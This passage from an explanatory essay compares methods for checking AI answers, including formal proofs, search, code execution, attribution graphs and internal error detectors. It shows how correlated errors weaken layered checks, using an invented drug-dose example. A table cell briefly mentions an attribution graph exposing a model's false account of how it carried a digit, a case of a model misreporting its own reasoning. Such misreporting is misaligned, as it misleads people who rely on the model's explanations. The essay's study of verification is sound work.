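A proof covering 1,000 steps gives 99.9% confidence if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Stating the guarantee this way is honest, but it means that a proof about a poorly understood system may provide very little confidence. Someone also has to estimate ε separately, because the proof doesn't provide it.

They also reply that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can plan reliably in the real world, which would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. I don't think this follows, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every plan.

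Their last and best reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can examine an explicit assumption, measure how often it fails, and shut the system down when it no longer holds. This justifies building world models, but it doesn't make their predictions certain.

Better AI will help with some of this. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI systems would soon be able to write difficult proofs, and today's systems can. With a DNA machine, though, stating the right theorem is harder than proving it. Before anyone can state it, models will have to help scientists gather data and test theories about living cells, which takes slow experiments as well as reasoning.

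A buyer would also need to know that the actual machine matches the one described in the proof. It could contain a faulty part or a secret modification, and a customer who uses an AI system over the internet can't inspect it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. This would make interference harder, but the buyer would still have to trust the factory and the sensors.

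Guarantees look much more achievable for a narrower property. A developer could prove that the machine's software never makes a DNA sequence on a list of known pathogens, rather than proving that a sequence is harmless. That would be useful, although it wouldn't cover new pathogens. The approach also suits systems that engineers already model well, such as power grids. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the tools and try them on problems of this kind.

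## What the methods cover together and what they leave open

Each of the eight cases leaves some kinds of error unchecked. If the methods miss different kinds of error, a system that combines them should let fewer errors through than any one method alone.

The table compares the cases on the five places where an answer can go wrong. "Checked" means the method tests that place thoroughly in the case named, and "partly" means it catches only some errors there. The checker column shows whether anyone has tested the checking method itself.

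| Method | Reading the question | Facts | Inference | The checker | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy checker | Partly: compares three translations of the answer, but all use one set of rules | Not checked: the customer's word that the kettle is faulty | Checked: whether the refund follows from the rules | Partly: a second prover can repeat the proof, but can't find the wrong "and" | Partly: lists the rules behind the verdict, not how the chatbot chose its answer |
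| Machine-checked proof | Checked: specialists vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis | Checked: only Lean's three standard axioms | Checked: every step of the Riemann proof | Partly: two kernels accepted the Collatz disproof, but two later checkers have soundness proofs | Not checked: Alpöge's note |
| Lean version of a written proof | Not checked: whether the Navier–Stokes problem was meant to allow an outside force | Checked: Lean lists any added axioms | Partly: the argument in the code, not the one in the paper | Partly: the kernel repaired after the Collatz episode | Not checked: people, not Lean, found the two mismatches |
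| Reasoning as a program | Partly: known answers expose a specification that accepts 0 as a maximum | Not checked: the wrong passenger's date of birth | Partly: 40 × 1.2 is exact, but it is the wrong calculation | Partly: fuzzing found a flaw in Lean's runtime | Checked: the shirt program is the calculation that ran |
| Search | Partly: SAFE drops irrelevant claims | Partly: finds the longer Tay Bridge, but accepts the "Brazilian aardvark" | Not checked: "to replace it" | Partly: researchers reviewed 100 disputed labels | Partly: compares citations with pages, not with the model's working |
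| Attribution graph | Partly: shows which words mattered, but not in the scrambled request | Not checked: shows that Haiku marked B as correct, not that B is correct | Not checked: two paths to 95 don't prove the sum | Partly: researchers changed features in Haiku | Partly: exposed the false account of carrying the 1, but graphs gave insight for only a quarter of prompts |
| Internal error detector | Partly: CRV flags some wrong steps on GSM8K, whatever the cause | Partly: a probe caught 72% of invented details | Partly: CRV flagged Llama's early multiplication | Partly: tests showed CRV doing worse than guessing on unfamiliar problems | Not checked: an alarm gives no reason |
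| Extracted program with a proof | Not checked: the adder's specification accepts 1023 + 1 = 0 | Not checked: the "bed" filter may miss a bed | Checked: the adder's proof covers every pair of 10-digit binary numbers | Not checked: the proof relies on Dafny | Checked: the readable adder is the program that runs |

Search is rated only "partly" for facts, although its purpose is to find them, because a page can be out of date or copied from a page that is wrong. A program is rated "checked" for explanation even when its answer is wrong, because the reader sees the same lines the computer ran.

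Machine-checked proof is the only method rated "checked" for reading the question, and only because specialists had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. That effort makes sense for a famous problem, but nobody will vet every question a customer types.

### When checks fail together

Suppose a system has three checks, and each one misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, the share of errors that gets past all three is

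0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Now suppose that all three checks miss the same 5% of errors because they share a misreading of the question. Each check still misses 10% in total, so it also misses 5 of the remaining 95 percentage points. If those other misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5.0%, which is fifty times as many. A developer who tested each check separately would see no difference between the two systems. Adding more checks with the same blind spot could never bring the figure below 5%, so it would be much better to reduce the shared misses from 5% to 4%.

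Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Using a better model as the checker may therefore help less than its accuracy suggests.

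Panels of models have the same problem. If k judges vote on an answer and the average correlation between their errors is φ, the panel is worth roughly this many independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.375, this gives 9 / 4, or 2.25 votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar figure for nine models from seven families, which carried about 2.0 to 2.5 votes' worth of information. At a correlation of 0.375, a panel of any size would be worth fewer than three votes.

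*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that an average can hide the cases where another check would be useful. It cites a system that calls the solver Z3 only when five models split three to two, which is when one more vote can change the result. But if all five models make the same mistake, the solver never runs. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses this by estimating when a panel's agreement is unreliable and checking the claims approved in those cases against outside sources.

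### Shared causes in the eight cases

Checks often share a source of error because one model does several jobs. If the model that answers a question also translates it into logic, it can misread the same thing both times. The AWS checker's three translations all rely on one set of extracted rules. The model that mispriced the shirt could repeat its mistake in its own test.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six small open-weight models check their own answers. The models answered questions about medical images, then judged their answers in a fresh conversation, and accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. All six were more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models. Having them solve the question again without seeing the original answer didn't help much, because the new answer matched or was compatible with the old mistake in 79.0% of cases.

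When the models used these verdicts as feedback over five rounds, they corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset. Medical images are a hard test, and models in a separate comparison accepted far fewer wrong answers about everyday images. But the experiment gives no evidence that repeating a check removes a shared mistake.

Asking a narrower question worked better. For example, a model may identify the left lung as affected, then identify the right lung on a second attempt. A fresh copy of the model, which sees neither answer, can then report which side the shadow is on. The system keeps the original answer only if this report supports it. The copy may still misread the image, but its task is simpler and the earlier answers can't bias it.

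Errors from more capable models can also be harder for a checker to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested how well 15 models check answers from 15 models. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to reject. Strong models were more likely to carry an early mistake consistently through to the end, and checkers accepted more of these errors.

Checks can depend on the same source even when they work differently. For example, a search and a probe could both miss the false name "Brazilian aardvark" if the model learned it from the same pages the search returns. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling something it has learned, so detectors have difficulty identifying false answers that come from the same process as true ones.

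Errors of this kind were more common on well-known topics, which usually have reliable sources. Adding a search to a detector could therefore correct many of the false memories that the detector misses, as long as the sources haven't repeated the same mistake.

### An illustration: a drug dose

The following design is an illustration that uses an invented drug and numbers. A nurse asks a chatbot how much of the drug to give a six-year-old with poor kidney function. The form gives the child's weight as "44". The clinic records weights in pounds, so the child weighs about 20 kg. The guideline is 10 mg per kilogram, halved for poor kidney function, with a maximum of 500 mg. The correct dose is 20 × 10 / 2 = 100 mg.

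The system searches for the guideline, checks the dose against a formal version of the rule, and runs code to do the arithmetic. An internal error detector, such as a probe, looks for invented details in the answer. Each part can catch a different mistake.

| The model's mistake | Its answer | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers an old guideline of 15 mg per kilogram | 150 mg | The search |
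| Forgets to halve the dose | 200 mg | The formal rule |
| Misplaces a decimal point | 10 mg | The executed arithmetic, with the formal rule as a backup |
| Cites a clinical trial that doesn't exist | 100 mg, with a false source | Possibly the error detector |
| Reads the weight as 44 kg | 220 mg | Nothing |

The last mistake more than doubles the dose, and all four parts rely on the same reading of the weight. The search still finds the right guideline, and the code correctly calculates 44 × 10 / 2. The formal rule accepts the result because 220 mg is the right dose for a 44 kg patient with poor kidney function. The detector is unlikely to respond because the number 44 is on the form.

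A fifth check would help only if it used different information. Six-year-olds typically weigh about 20 kg, so a rule comparing weight with age would flag 44 kg. The software could also ask the nurse whether the weight is in pounds or kilograms. Like the question about the side of the shadow, this checks the one detail that determines which answer is right.

*Vancomycert* (2026) describes a neural network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin, with a proof that its repeated doses never take the drug above the level at which it risks damaging the kidneys. That is a much stronger guarantee than a maximum dose, but a proof about dosing can't correct errors in a patient's record. *CPUNeSy* (2026) warns of the same problem in medicine and law, where a model can misread a clinical note or a contract and the inference that follows can still pass formal verification.

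### Removing one part at a time

In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested a real system with two of these parts on 940 medical calculations, such as estimates of kidney function. The system looks up the formula and then runs Python code to apply it. It got 64.7% of the calculations right with both parts, 53.1% without the code, and 25.6% without the lookup.

The table shows the errors that a language-model judge found when the small model Llama 3.1 8B did the calculations. One answer can contain several kinds of error.

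| Kind of error | Ordinary chain of thought | Code only | Lookup only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Wrong value taken from the patient's notes | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
| Misjudged clinical meaning | 305 | 318 | 238 | 223 |

Each part removed most of the errors it was designed for. With both, wrong formulas fell by 78% and arithmetic errors by 83%, but wrong values from the notes, which resemble the misread weight, fell by only 21%. The judge's labels are imperfect, since its agreement with experts on wrong values was 75%, but the contrast is too large for labelling errors to explain.

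The combined system wasn't the best choice for questions that use a scoring rule rather than an equation. GPT-4o got 62.2% of these right with one worked example and 51.0% with the combined system. Wang and colleagues suggest that the example also showed the model how to interpret a patient's notes, which a formula alone doesn't do.

Purpose-built calculators may work better than looking up information or running code alone. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* reports an experiment by Goodell and colleagues in which such calculators outperformed both methods and reduced wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents. A tested calculator has the right formula built in, so the model only has to choose the calculator and supply the patient's values.

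In systems with a formal solver, much of the gain in accuracy seems to come from the solver. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (2026) describes software that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. Translating the criteria into a formal structure barely improved accuracy, but adding the solver Z3 raised it substantially. A further component, which fills gaps in a patient's record with plausible assumptions, gave the best average accuracy, 72.8%, but lowered accuracy on the 2021 cases from 70.3% to 69.1%.

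Retrieval can also help a solver. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of zkEVMs Using LLM-Guided Constraint Synthesis* (2026) tests a system that looks for faults in software used to prove that blockchain programs ran correctly. Its detection rate fell to 71.6% without the retrieved examples and to 75.8% without the step that splits the code into smaller pieces. When the language model made the final judgement instead of the solver, the system did little better than a language model alone.

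A language model can also sometimes correct the formal part. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) describes a set of rules about medicines that includes deliberate mistakes. The rules implied that 25 opioids were not addictive, and GPT-4o disagreed every time. This test is easy because any model trained on medical text should know that opioids are addictive. A subtle error in a dose rule would be much harder to notice.

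None of these experiments uses interpretability. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) does combine it with tool use, by using a model's internal activity to detect wrong tool calls. On the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the detector caught 86% of the wrong calls. It caught more than the two methods it was compared with, neither of which was a formal check, but a smaller share of the calls it flagged were actually wrong.

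A brief search found no study that tests formal checking, tools and interpretability together. All three would plausibly catch more errors than any two, but testing this would require an experiment that removes each method in turn and counts the errors the other two miss. Testing the methods separately can't show how often they miss the same errors.

### Frameworks for combined systems

The RAIL principles offer a way to describe such systems. Chiatti and colleagues place each system on four scales:

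- Reasoning: how explicit the steps are.
- Assurances: what guarantees the system gives that it meets its requirements.
- Interfacing: how well people and the system can exchange information that both can use.
- Learning: how the system combines data with knowledge that people supply.

The scales help show what a design gives up. AlphaProof, for instance, has strong assurances but can't explain its choice of lemmas. The scales are less helpful for finding the flaw in the dosage system, because its formal rule would count as an assurance even though the rule accepts 220 mg. Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment is only qualitative and needs formal definitions and metrics before engineers can use it.

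*A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework called Verification, Traceability and Correction. Verification means proving that a system obeys a rule. Traceability means recording the reasoning behind a decision in readable steps, and correction means fixing an error without fully retraining the model.

They rate systems in which a solver determines the final answer as high on verification and traceability but low on correction, because improving the network that guides the solver requires retraining. They rate systems that pass a network's output to symbolic rules as low on verification but high on traceability and correction. The dosage system fits this second description. Nobody can prove that the model will read every form correctly, but a log entry of "weight: 44 kg" gives a pharmacist a chance to notice the mistake and change one number.

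Guo and colleagues go too far when they call a solver's output correct by definition, since the solver may have received the wrong problem. Their survey does report a large improvement from combining GPT-4 with a rule-based program to select medical reports for a study. The combined system had a perfect F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 1.00, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4 alone. This was one narrow task with clear rules, so other medical tasks may benefit much less.

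### Rejected correct answers, delay and access

Every added check is another chance to reject a correct answer. Suppose an answer has to pass four checks, and each one wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers. If these mistakes are independent, only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of correct answers get through. The loss is smaller when the checks wrongly reject the same answers.

The narrower image check in Jin's experiments rejected 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also 12.1% of the correct ones. This was worthwhile because more than half of the accepted answers were wrong. If only 50 of 1,000 accepted answers were wrong, the same check would catch about 12 of them and reject about 115 correct ones. A cautious system can fail to confirm most correct answers, as the AWS checker did at its strictest setting, where it confirmed only 14.9% of them.

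A system can return an unconfirmed answer with a warning instead of discarding it. *CPUNeSy* recommends clearly separating checked answers from unchecked ones and showing the user the source evidence, which checker ran and whether it abstained. For the dosage system, that display should include the weight and its unit, because the nurse is the person most likely to know that 44 kg is wrong.

Some checks take much longer than others. Guo and colleagues cite a system that tests an agent's actions against rules in milliseconds, and a method for checking explanations that took 59 seconds with one kind of logic and 104 seconds with another. A nurse could wait a minute for an unusual prescription, but most people wouldn't wait that long for every chatbot reply. Running the slow checks only on doubtful answers saves time and money, but it also lets confident mistakes through.

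Some checks also require access that users don't have. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that monitoring a model's internal activity suits in-house teams better than outside validators. A hospital that uses a chatbot over the internet could look up the guideline, apply its own dose rule and rerun the arithmetic, but it would need the developer's cooperation to use the error detector.
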